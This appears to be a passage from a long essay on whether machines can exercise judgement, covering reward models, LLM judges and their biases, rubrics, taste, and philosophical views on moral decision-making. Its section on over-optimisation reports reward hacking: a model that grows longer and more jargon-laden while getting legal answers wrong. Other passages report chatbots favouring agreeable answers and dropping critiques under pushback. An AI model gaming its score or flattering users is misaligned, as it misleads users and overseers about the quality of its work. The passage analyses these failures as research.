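Even where people judge well, better prediction makes only some of their judgement more valuable. In the 2018 model, it raises the value of spotting reasons to hold back and lowers the value of spotting reasons to go ahead. The decision-maker may notice a hidden opportunity that makes the risky action better than it looked, or a hidden cost that makes it worse. Without a prediction, she would choose the safe action by default, so only a hidden opportunity can change her decision. Once a machine predicts good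 conditions, she would take the risk by default, so only a hidden cost can change her decision.

In the same paper's model, a manager is formally in charge of many decisions, and the fewer she watches, the better she judges each of those. She therefore does best to concentrate on the ones where her judgement matters most and let the machine decide the rest, including some where she would have improved on its choice. She keeps formal authority over the decisions she leaves to the machine, but the machine has what the economists call real authority.

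In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), the economist Andrea Prat takes a stronger view of the human role. Prat accepts that cheaper prediction will raise the demand for judgement, but calls judgement an intrinsically different problem that nobody can solve by analysing big data. For example, a university can train a program on past records to predict applicants' grades, but the university still won't know how admitting students with high grades affects its long-term aims, such as producing ethical and successful graduates. Applicants will also change their behaviour once they learn what the program rewards, and the university has no data on that new behaviour.

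Prat is right that a record of grades doesn't contain the answer. But the university's staff don't have it either, and he recommends that they look for it through theory, retrospective studies and qualitative research. A machine that could do such research would not be limited to the grades, so his argument applies to programs that only find patterns in past data.

### Finding something to improve

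The model starts once somebody has a decision to make, so it leaves out question-setting. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) add part of it. They describe a worker who keeps improving a piece of work until she can't think of anything else to improve. She needs skill in carrying out each improvement and two kinds of judgement. Payoff judgement is knowing what to do in a given state, such as which treatment suits a diagnosis. Opportunity judgement is noticing that something could be better, which they compare to the skill of finding problems in science.

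In the simplest version, the worker notices another improvement with probability γ each time, and each improvement brings a net benefit M, so the total expected value is γM / (1 − γ). A designer with γ = 0.8 makes four improvements on average, and one with γ = 0.5 makes one. If a design program raises the benefit of each improvement from 10 to 15, it adds 20 to the first designer's expected value and 5 to the second's. Opportunity judgement always complements such a tool, and payoff judgement usually does, but it may not if the tool leads people to put in so much less effort that their work gets worse.

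The economists expect AI to narrow the gaps between workers at first, because it replaces skill in execution, and later to widen them again as differences in judgement matter more. They have little evidence that separates execution from judgement. They cite Roldán-Monés (2024), who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. The tool made the weaker debaters clearer, while the stronger ones improved in areas such as refutation and credibility. The economists treat clarity as execution and the stronger debaters' gains as judgement, which is plausible, but the study wasn't designed to measure either.

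Their prediction also depends on people finding the opportunities. If the design program could also raise anyone's γ to 0.8, the less perceptive designer would go from 10 to 60 and the more perceptive one from 40 to 60. The tool would then remove the difference in judgement instead of magnifying it. The economists mention in a footnote that a tool might improve opportunity judgement directly, but their basic model leaves this out.

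### Whether models already have the judgement

By 2026 at least one of the three had given up the idea that judgement is beyond machines in principle. In the podcast interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks* (Justified Posteriors), Goldfarb admits that he hadn't expected language and coding to become prediction problems so quickly. With enough data, he says, a machine can learn to predict judgement, and people then move on to higher-level decisions. He still sees limits, because there may never be enough data on some judgements, people's tastes change, and nobody observes what would have happened if they had chosen differently. One of the hosts, the economist Andrey Fradkin, replied that people can't observe that either, and Goldfarb agreed. His co-author Agrawal has conceded less, at least in public. In *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal,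 2025), he maintains that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs.

Fradkin's main disagreement with Goldfarb was about whether AI already has judgement. They were discussing an automatic sprinkler that stays off, letting the plants die, because the system sees people with umbrellas at a protest and infers that it is raining. For Goldfarb, the inference is a failure of prediction, and judgement is deciding whether avoiding such errors is worth the expense. Fradkin suggested that the AI might already have that judgement as well, because a system that can reason and use the internet could look up the weather when it is unsure, which means deciding that the plants are worth the trouble of checking.

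Goldfarb replied that no model is perfect, and someone has to decide how to act when a model is right 99.99 per cent of the time rather than 99.9999 per cent. He also asked whose judgement is involved. The people who build a model decide which errors are worth fixing, so a firm that buys it has let the seller make some of its judgements about what matters.

This is a good reason to hold the builders responsible, but it doesn't show that a person must make each judgement. A model given the cost of a dead plant could also calculate how much to spend on accuracy. Goldfarb's final argument is that machines exist to serve human wants, so finding out what those wants are will always require people. The standard then comes from people, but a machine may be better at applying it. Leila's tastes determine whether Oslo is worth 12 or −4 to her, but the program may judge them more accurately than she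 does.

Goldfarb has a better argument for the comparative claim, from recent work on jobs whose tasks depend on one another. When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, she can spend more time on the rest and get better at them, so a machine has to perform better to replace her at those too. He describes a man at a large healthcare organisation who used to build AI tools. Now more than 20 people a week try to sell him one, and he picks one or two, based on which decisions he knows his colleagues would refuse to give up. Goldfarb accepts that an AI could in principle make these choices, but thinks that is a long way off.

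A machine might also help people judge without taking over. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues propose algorithms that act as thought partners, helping people work out what they would choose after careful thought and with all the available information. In Leila's case, such a program might ask how she coped with her last dark winter and leave the decision about Oslo to her.

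## Models trained to judge quality

The program that predicts whether Leila would love Oslo is imaginary, but AI companies routinely train models to predict what people will like. Most of these models judge text. Nobody can fully define a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Burck's programmers had the same problem with Shakespeare, since nobody could tell them exactly what makes him good. Companies collect many of these preferences, use them to train a reward model that scores answers, and then train a chatbot to write answers that score well. According to *Writer-R1* (2026), which applies a later version of the method to open-ended writing, researchers used human comparisons in this way for text generation in 2019 and 2020, and for following instructions in 2022.

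### From comparisons to a score

In an invented example, a customer complains that her lamp arrived broken, and a chatbot drafts two replies. One apologises and offers a refund, and the other explains the returns policy in four paragraphs. A rater picks the reply she prefers and doesn't have to say why. Other raters do the same for thousands of other pairs.

The reward model is usually a language model that someone has altered to produce a single number instead of text. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way of ranking things from paired comparisons, links these numbers to the raters' choices:

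chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if A's score is higher by 1, and 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices more probable. The adjustment is larger when a choice conflicts more with the current scores. If A's score is 1 higher than B's and the rater picks A, the adjustment to the gap is proportional to 0.27, the probability the formula gave to B. If she picks B, it is proportional to 0.73. After enough comparisons, the model can score replies that no rater has seen.

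Goldberg did something similar when he fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, and a reward model also averages out some of the raters' inconsistency. But Goldberg supplied 11 test scores as the inputs to his formula, while a reward model takes in the whole text and learns which cues to use, so there is no separate role for Dawes's expert, who decides what to look for.

The score also leaves out some information about the raters' preferences. A gap of 1 could mean that every rater slightly prefers A, or that 73 per cent strongly prefer A and 27 per cent strongly prefer B. Because the formula puts all replies on one scale, it can't represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

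Once the reward model is ready, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's original behaviour, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The raters saw only replies of the original kind, so the scores become less reliable as the replies change.

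### Judges that follow written instructions

An LLM judge needs no special training. Someone asks an ordinary language model which of two replies is better, or how many marks out of ten a reply deserves. Often the judge also gets a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives a formula in which the judge scores each criterion separately and the total is the weighted sum. For the broken lamp, the rubric might give three points for offering a remedy, one for apologising and one for staying under 100 words. This is the kind of linear model Dawes recommended, except that a machine also decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

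Applying a standard this way is very cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on about four fifths of a set of 402 requests. Experts had prepared an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria per request, and another language model applied them throughout the training at a total cost of about $12.

People can also supply a short list of general principles instead of separate criteria for each request. A language model compares pairs of replies and picks the one that fits the principles better, and developers then train a reward model on its choices instead of human raters' choices. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022 called constitutional AI. A few pages of text can replace many thousands of human comparisons, but a shorter text leaves more of the standard for the model to fill in. For example, the principle "be honest" doesn't determine how bluntly to answer someone who asks whether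 her first novel is any good.

### How often judges and people agree

In 2023, strong LLM judges agreed with people's preferences in over 80 per cent of general chat comparisons, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). More recent tests cover more kinds of work, and some also report how often people agree with each other. In *MKA* (2026), judges decided whether professional work met specific pass-or-fail criteria. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), they decided whether a chatbot's reply matched the description of a violation. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of tasks from many occupations, they compared two finished pieces of work, one by a professional and one by a model, and decided which was better.

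| Test | Agreement between judge and people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| *MKA*: does the work meet this criterion? | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *EUDAIMONIA*: is the reply a violation of this kind? | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *GDPval*: which piece of work is better? | 65.7% | 70.8% |

In every row, the model judges' agreement rate comes within about five percentage points of the human rate. Both rates fall as the question becomes more open, so 65.7 per cent on an open question may be better than it looks.

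Models and people sometimes disagree because the standard is vague. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) and 13 language models used the same written instructions to classify texts from 14 political science studies, for example as negative campaigning or not. The task didn't involve judging quality. The models disagreed with people mostly on texts that also divided people. When they clarified the instructions for one study, agreement among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement for several recent models rose to between 0.54 and 0.64.

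A model judge can also fail where people agree. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of 300 responses had an average correlation of 0.967, so human inconsistency can't explain why two small language models gave different ratings.

The hardest tests so far involve creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance, collected 1,800 pairs of stories, poems, scripts and other pieces, and screened out bad grammar, factual errors and large differences in length, so that the pieces in each pair differed mostly in originality, style or emotional effect. LLM judges picked the piece that trained annotators preferred 53.9 per cent of the time, and conventional reward models did so 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested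 a mostly newer set of models on a sample of these pairs, and they averaged 57.8 per cent.

A pair qualified if two of the three annotators preferred the same piece, so one annotator disagreed with some of the "right" answers, and even a perceptive reader wouldn't score 100 per cent. One small reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score, reached 81.8 per cent in English and 73.3 per cent in Chinese. That would be strong evidence against the capability claim if it were confirmed, but two similar models scored only 50 to 63 per cent. The results also need checking because the English figures for two of the conventional reward models are identical in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

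It also matters whose preferences the judge has to match. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that one group of readers, mostly experts, gave more weight than other readers did to expressive style and to how a story develops its themes. This helps explain why some studies find AI stories better than human ones and others find them worse. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), an LLM judge's scores for novelty predicted the preferences of both experts and the crowd, but its scores for whether an expression made sense in context predicted only the crowd's. A company that wants a model to judge fiction must decide which readers the model should learn from, and it can't make that decision by comparing agreement rates.

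### Length, order and the judge's own style

Raters tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models learn this preference, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). LLM judges can make a similar mistake. Chen and colleagues describe a chemist's question about how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. One answer ran to about 12,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. The LLM judge gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

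Many judges are also sensitive to the order of the answers. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two pieces of creative writing in each pair, GPT-4o-mini reversed its verdict 78.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 46 per cent and Kimi K2.6 10.6 per cent. Running each comparison in both orders detects these reversals but doesn't show which piece is better.

Researchers disagree about how much LLM judges favour their own writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about the same, with AI slightly ahead on two of 11 qualities, while an LLM judge strongly preferred the AI stories. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model it tested on medical questions ranked its own answer more favourably than other models ranked it. Hiding the models' names made little difference, so the judges seem to respond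 to something in the text itself.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), however, argues that much of judges' apparent favouritism towards their own answers comes from uncertainty. When a judge can't tell which answer is better, its vote is partly arbitrary, and a researcher may mistake some of those votes for bias. The paper repeated four well-known studies, taking as a baseline each judge's votes on pairs that didn't include its own answer. Uncertainty explained 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference on average. The medical study compares several judges' rankings of the same answer, so it avoids a different error, counting a judge as biased when its answer really was the best. Some self-preference probably remains, but the early studies seem to have overstated it. Switching to another judge from the same company may not remove it, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites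 several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family.

Human judges have biases too, and the preference for longer answers began with people. But different people's errors partly cancel, as they did when Goldberg averaged the judgments of 29 psychologists. A company may use one LLM judge for millions of verdicts, and that judge's errors are all biased in the same direction, so they don't cancel.

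### Training too hard against a score

A small bias in a judge can do serious damage once someone trains another model to maximize the judge's score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example with three possible answers, where the score is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature, such as an impressive tone.

| Answer | How often the untrained model gives it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
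|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | **0.64** |

Before training, the score's correlation with true quality is about 0.88, because the misleading third answer is very rare. Average quality is 0.74. But a model trained only to maximise the score will always give the third answer, and quality falls to 0.4. Checking answers from before training would not have revealed the problem, because the third answer becomes common only through training.

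In the best-known experiment on over-optimisation of a learned score, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the score kept rising with further optimisation, while a separate measure of quality improved at first and then got worse. That measure was itself a reward model, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes, so the experiment doesn't directly show that people would have liked the later answers less.

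In a more recent example, *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and tested it on 320 others that had known correct answers. The model got 141 of these right before training but wrong afterwards, while only four changed from wrong to right. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. Someone reading them without checking the law might well have thought the model had improved.

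The decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that scoring every answer too high by the same amount does no harm, because the answers are still ranked correctly. Errors are dangerous when they favour something the model can learn to produce. Companies can limit the damage by stopping training early, or by training several reward models and distrusting scores on which they differ. They can also collect new human comparisons and retrain the reward model, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the last.

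Wiener's bottle factory failed because its owner stated the wrong goal. With a reward model, nobody states the goal, so nobody can check it for mistakes before training starts. People have to find the mistakes by looking at what the trained model produces, which for now is a good practical reason to keep them involved.

### Where the standard comes from

Someone may accept that machines can apply a standard but argue that people still supply it. A reward model learns from people's choices, and an LLM judge follows people's instructions. On this view, the judge is like an examiner who marks scripts using the exam board's scheme.

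The comparison fits a rubric written by experts, but fits a reward model less well, because the raters never agreed on a marking scheme. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of comparisons and found that the preferred answer was, on average, more agreeable than the rejected one. The result held with three LLM judges of agreeableness, although they often disagreed about individual pairs. Few people would include agreement with the reader in a marking scheme. A model that learns from these choices may acquire a standard that no one decided was good.

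Models now write many of the rubrics as well. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models read a reference answer to each medical or scientific question and drafted 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Those criteria provided the reward for training other models. In *R2-Write* (2026), Claude wrote the rubrics for a set of writing tasks, three other models applied them, and three human experts reviewed the verdicts afterwards.

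In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how good such rubrics are. They took 1,147 pairs of answers to requests in areas such as coding, science and general chat, and had experts write criteria for each request without seeing the answers. GPT-5.1 picked the answer that people preferred 51.5 per cent of the time with no rubric, 54.6 per cent with a rubric it wrote itself and 82.9 per cent with the experts' rubric. The other six models showed a similar pattern, scoring 22 to 27 points higher with the experts' rubrics than with their own. Having models write more rubrics, or revise them repeatedly, barely helped.

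In one case, a user typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric checked whether the answer requested the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded an answer that assumed 3 per cent and penalised one that asked for the rate. The model could do the arithmetic but misjudged what a good answer needed.

These results support the view that people are better at setting criteria, but probably exaggerate the advantage. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. They also counted a verdict as correct if it matched human preferences, which favors human criteria. If a model had a different standard that was better in some way, the test would count its disagreements with people as mistakes.

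The advantage can also shrink when a model has examples to learn from. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had a language model write rubrics for comparing expert writing from research papers with a model's attempt at the same text. At first the rubrics favoured the model's version by 7.6 to 3.4, partly because they penalised the experts for leaving out detail on purpose. Another language model then revised the instructions for writing the rubrics, using cases where the rubrics had wrongly favoured the model's text. After several rounds, the rubrics favoured the experts' writing by 5.0 to 2.7 on papers not used in the revisions. The models identified what made the expert writing better, but people had supplied that writing and the assumption that it was better.

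*Rubricon* (2026) also automates rubric drafting, though it still recommends that human experts review every rubric. That seems sensible given the evidence from RubricBench. But if an expert approves a model's rubric unchanged, people have supplied the standard only in the sense that they could have rejected it.

In a weaker sense, the standard always comes from people, because language models learn from human writing. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby makes the related point in Nguyen (2026), *Why We Like Things*, that language models already contain people's judgements of taste, from literary criticism to ratings of answers. But human critics also learn their standards from other people, and we still regard their judgements as their own. If learning from people is enough to make a standard human, the reply that standards come from people is true of every model trained on human text, and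 it doesn't show that people have any particular job to do.

### The dispute over taste

Many people in the technology industry now say taste is the part of the work that will remain human. Nguyen quotes Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, calling taste "a new core skill". The essay *Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, makes an unusual argument for this view, defining taste by what a person rejects. Tolstoy found Shakespeare repulsive and tedious, and Nabokov dismissed Faulkner, Hemingway and Dostoevsky, yet nobody would say either man lacked taste. Both were willing to reject admired work and stand by that verdict no matter who objected.

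According to the essay, chatbots can't do this without losing customers. A company sells its chatbot to millions of people with different tastes, and some would leave if it told them their favourite film was bad. So companies train chatbots to please, and a chatbot that praises spring to one person and autumn to another doesn't really prefer either. The author sent the essay to a chatbot, which found five flaws and withdrew all five when the author argued back.

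The preference for agreeable answers in the comparison data supports the claim that training encourages chatbots to please. The story about the five flaws is weaker evidence, because the chatbot was right to drop its objections if they were as poor as the author believed. The author was also hardly a neutral judge of them. Sticking to a judgment isn't enough for good taste, since a person can be stubbornly wrong about books.

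The main weakness is that the argument is about which products sell, which doesn't support the "never" in the title. The essay concedes that AI is "not intrinsically incapable" of discernment and blames the companies' commercial incentives. One reader commented that it had in effect explained how to make a machine with taste, by letting the machine be opinionated. The incentive also applies mainly to chatbots that talk to the person whose taste is in question. A publisher that wanted a model to reject 99 of every 100 manuscripts would have no reason to make it flatter the authors, who might never see its verdicts.

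GPT-5.2 reversed 46 per cent of its verdicts on creative writing when the order of the pieces was swapped, even though no user was pressing it to change them. Commercial pressure therefore can't be the whole explanation for weak preferences. Kimi K2.6 reversed a much smaller share, which suggests that more consistent judges are possible, though in that test it matched the annotators' preferences no better than several less consistent models.

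*"Taste" Will Not Save You* (Su, 2026) challenges the belief by questioning human judgment. Su argues that some people use "taste" to mean whatever AI can't do yet, so the word's meaning changes with each new model. Others mean the ability to know what the public will love. He accepts that a few people, such as Steve Jobs, have had this ability, but says that most of the product managers who rely on it to keep their jobs don't have it, or at least have no more of it than AI. His evidence is mostly his own experience of colleagues. A fair test would ask product managers and a model to predict which of several unreleased products will sell, then compare their predictions with the sales figures.

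## Moral judgement by people and by machines

Many people who would let a machine choose between two products wouldn't let it decide whether a man should report his brother to the police. No sales figures or similar data could show whether he should. Philosophers and computer scientists have given very different reasons for people's reluctance to let a machine decide this question.

### Weizenbaum on what computers ought not to do

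Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s. The program imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it, and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with such programs. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but that "they ought not be given such tasks" (quoted in the essay *Judging Computation*). He thought that even when a machine reaches the correct decision, it does so on a basis that no human being should accept.

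Suppose a court has to decide whether a six-year-old girl will live with her grandmother or her uncle. A judge listens to everyone and draws on what she knows about childhood and loss. A program compares the case with 40,000 earlier ones and finds that similar children did better with grandparents. Both choose the grandmother, but Weizenbaum would still object to letting the program decide, because it has never lived a human life and so doesn't understand what the girl could lose.

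Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short account of Joseph Weizenbaum's book of the same name, describes his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is computation, which people can eventually program. Choosing comes from judgement, which also takes in non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

The philosopher James Moor questioned this sort of contrast in a 1979 article on whether there are decisions computers should never make. His example was a checkers program like Samuel's. A human player could choose her moves by the same weighted sum, and we would still say she had decided on them. Moor thought that whether a computer should make a particular kind of decision depends mainly on how competent it is, although he wanted people to keep decisions about their basic goals and values.

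Weizenbaum gave two reasons for his view, and only one is independent of what machines can do. According to Just Tech, he thought that computers would always lack compassion and wisdom. This is a capability claim, which a machine with compassion would refute. He also made a pure authority claim, writing that computers should not take over some human functions, whatever computers can be made to do, because those functions involve respect, understanding and love between people. On this view, the girl's family is owed a decision made by another person, much as the hiring manager thought her company owed rejected applicants an explanation.

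It is hard to say which decisions Weizenbaum's argument covers. He also wanted great caution about any use of computers with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he feared would help governments listen to conversations. Few people now think it was wrong to build a machine that takes dictation, even if they share his fear of surveillance. He also didn't think that involving a person was enough by itself. The University of St Andrews' lecture notes on *Computer Power and Human Reason* retell his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They felt that a moral objection wouldn't be enough, so they suggested laying landmines over wide areas instead. In Weizenbaum's terms, the scientists had calculated when they should have judged.

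### Smith on reckoning and caring

In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk, the University of Toronto philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls the calculative rationality at which computers excel "reckoning". He applies the term both to early AI, which followed written rules, and to later AI, which learns from data. He distinguishes reckoning from judgement, which the university's announcement of his 2019 book describes as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action.

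Smith's central requirement is that whoever judges must care about the world their thoughts represent. Suppose a pharmacist's screen gives a customer's age as 18 months, and the customer at the counter is an old man. She knows the record is wrong, because a record is supposed to match the person it describes. She also cares that he doesn't go home with a baby's dose. A program might flag a conflict between the recorded age and a photograph, but in Smith's view it would only be comparing two representations. It wouldn't understand that there is a man at the counter, and it would have nothing at stake if he came to harm. Smith took this idea partly from the philosopher John Haugeland, who had complained that computers don't give a damn.

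It is hard to say what evidence would count for or against Smith's claim. If caring affects behaviour, systems that don't care should do worse, especially in situations their makers didn't foresee, where only concern for the outcome would lead anyone to check. Researchers can test this, and a system that reliably checked in such situations would be evidence against Smith. If caring doesn't affect behaviour, no test can count against his claim, but the claim then gives us no reason to expect worse verdicts from a machine.

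Smith seems to have meant the testable version, at least in part. According to a review, the thesis of his book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, is about AI systems "as we currently know them", so he wasn't ruling out machine judgement for ever. The systems of 2019 sorted images and translated sentences. Microsoft's diagnostic system, which orders a test when its leading hypotheses conflict, does more of what the pharmacist did. Smith could fairly reply that it orders tests because its designers told it to, and that it would diagnose patients who don't exist in just the same way.

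Smith also warned against giving work that needs judgement to systems that can only reckon, and he feared that people impressed by reckoning would come to expect no more than that from each other. This supports keeping people in charge for as long as machines don't care about the world, but it doesn't support the full authority claim, because Smith's reason would no longer apply if machines did care.

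### Chang on options that are on a par

We usually assume that when we compare two options, the first must be better than the second, worse, or equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, argued for a fourth possibility, that two comparable options may be "on a par", with neither better and the two not equally good.

Suppose Maya can train as a paramedic or as a teacher. She has tried both, knows the pay and the hours, and has thought about it for months. Neither seems better to her. Someone might say that the two careers must then be exactly as good as each other. Chang's small-improvement argument is meant to show that this is wrong:

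1. For Maya, neither career is better than the other.
2. Teaching with an extra £500 a year is better than teaching without it.
3. Teaching with the extra £500 is still not better than being a paramedic.
4. If the two careers had been exactly equal, anything better than one would also be better than the other.

It follows that Maya's two options were not equal. If they were, the smallest advantage would be enough to decide between them, just as a pound off is enough to decide between two shops selling the same kettle at the same price. But Maya would find it odd if £500 a year decided what she did with her life.

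Maya might conclude instead that the careers can't be compared at all, but Chang has another argument against that. It starts with a dreadful paramedic's job, with endless night shifts and a bullying manager, which is clearly worse than teaching. A series of tiny improvements then turns it into the good job Maya has in mind. Chang thinks that no single tiny step could make two comparable options incomparable, so the good job must be comparable with teaching as well.

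If the careers are on a par, Maya's reasons don't favour either one, and more thinking won't change that. Chang says Maya can still decide by committing to one. By committing to teaching, she would give herself a new reason to teach. Tossing a coin could also settle which job she takes, but it wouldn't make teaching any more her own.

### Passing hard choices to people

Chang has applied this to AI, notably in the essay *Human in the Loop!* (2024). Most systems are built on the assumption that one option must be better than another or equal to it. If a reward model gave Maya's two careers the same score, for example, the extra £500 would put teaching ahead, and a program that always took the higher score would choose teaching every time. Chang proposes building systems that detect when options are on a par and pass those choices to a person, who can then commit to one option.

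The recognition is not technically difficult in a simple case. In an invented example, Maya rates being a paramedic at 9 for excitement and 5 for security, and teaching at 5 for excitement and 9 for security. She can't say exactly how much each matters, but any weight for excitement between 40 and 60 per cent seems reasonable to her. A pay rise adds 0.1 to the total for teaching.

| Career | Total if excitement counts for 40% | Total if excitement counts for 60% |
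|---|---|---|
| Paramedic | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Teacher | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Teacher with £500 more | 7.5 | 6.7 |

A program could be designed to rank one option above another only if it scores higher at every reasonable weight. Teaching with the rise would then rank above teaching without it, but neither would rank above being a paramedic, so the program would leave the choice to Maya. These rankings match her judgements in the small-improvement argument.

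But someone has to set the range of reasonable weights. If the range were 55 to 60 per cent, the program would rank the paramedic's job first at every weight and never consult her. Whoever sets the range therefore decides which choices the program treats as hard, and in a commercial product the manufacturer is likely to set it.

Commitment is also a more natural way to settle choices about one's own life than choices about other people's. If two patients' claims to a kidney are equally urgent but very different, and are on a par, a surgeon's commitment gives neither patient a reason to accept the result. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, shows how easily one person's commitments can settle matters for everyone. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how a medical ethicist trained it. For each case, such as a patient refusing treatment, she rated how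 strongly each possible response engaged four duties (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and said which response was right. The program then derived a rule that reproduced her verdicts. It needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and its advice in new cases was an estimate of what she would say.

Some philosophers think that parity is only vagueness. John Broome developed the best-known version of this view in the 1990s. "Bald" is vague because some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. If "better career" is vague in the same way, Maya's options are a borderline case, and they remain one when teaching pays an extra £500. The small-improvement argument would then mistakenly move from "it isn't clearly true that teaching is better" to "teaching isn't better". Chang's argument from tiny steps may have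 a similar flaw, since it resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

Chang replies that we can settle a borderline case of "bald" by laying down a rule, and no important question remains. If Maya laid down a rule that teaching counts as better, she would still have to decide which life to lead. This reply has some force, but the difference might be due to the stakes. Suppose a man faces five extra years in prison if the shed he burned down counts as a "building". Whether it counts may be just a case of vagueness, but we would still be appalled if a judge settled it with an arbitrary rule.

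The dispute matters for the proposal because it affects what should happen after the program in the table flags a choice. The program would flag the same choices on either view, since a range of weights can represent vagueness as well as parity. If the standard is vague, people could sharpen it once, in advance, and leave a machine to apply it. If Chang is right, each person has to make the commitment herself, each time. It is also possible that one career really is better for Maya and she doesn't know which, in which case a good enough predictor might be able to identify it.

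Chang's argument therefore supports the authority claim only for hard choices. It also supports a narrow capability claim, that no machine can make Maya's commitment for her. It doesn't rule out machines settling everything else, and it has no bearing on the comparative claim.

### Blind comparisons of moral advice

Psychologists have tested how machines' moral reasoning looks to people who don't know where it came from. An early comparison, *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), used 50 questions from 10 well-known advice columns. Each of 404 people saw one question with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's. They found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete and empathetic.

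Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked GPT-4 and 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of 10 briefly described acts was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, they paired GPT-4's first answer with the best student answer. A sample of 286 American adults, representative by age, gender and ethnicity, then compared the answers in each pair on 10 qualities. Only seven of the adults guessed that a machine had written any of the answers.

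Aharoni and colleagues scored each quality from −10, if a participant preferred GPT-4 in all 10 pairs, to +10, if she always preferred the student. The average was −2.96 for intelligence, −2.10 for agreement, −1.54 for trustworthiness and −1.17 for virtue. The difference for compassion was not significant. They report a large overall effect (r = −0.64), but this figure measures how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4, not how strongly. The preference was widespread but fairly modest. A score of −2 could mean that a participant preferred GPT-4 in six pairs and the student in four.

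When participants learned that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, they usually identified it, and 80 per cent of them were correct more than half the time. Many said they could tell from word choice and length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes the ratings to style. The moral questions were also easy. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to rob a man at gunpoint, so participants were mostly judging how well each writer explained a verdict they already held.

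Danica Dillion and colleagues set a harder test in a 2025 study, comparing GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist, on 50 of his readers' dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its advantage. In a separate study of 501 American adults, GPT-3.5's moral explanations also scored slightly higher than ordinary people's.

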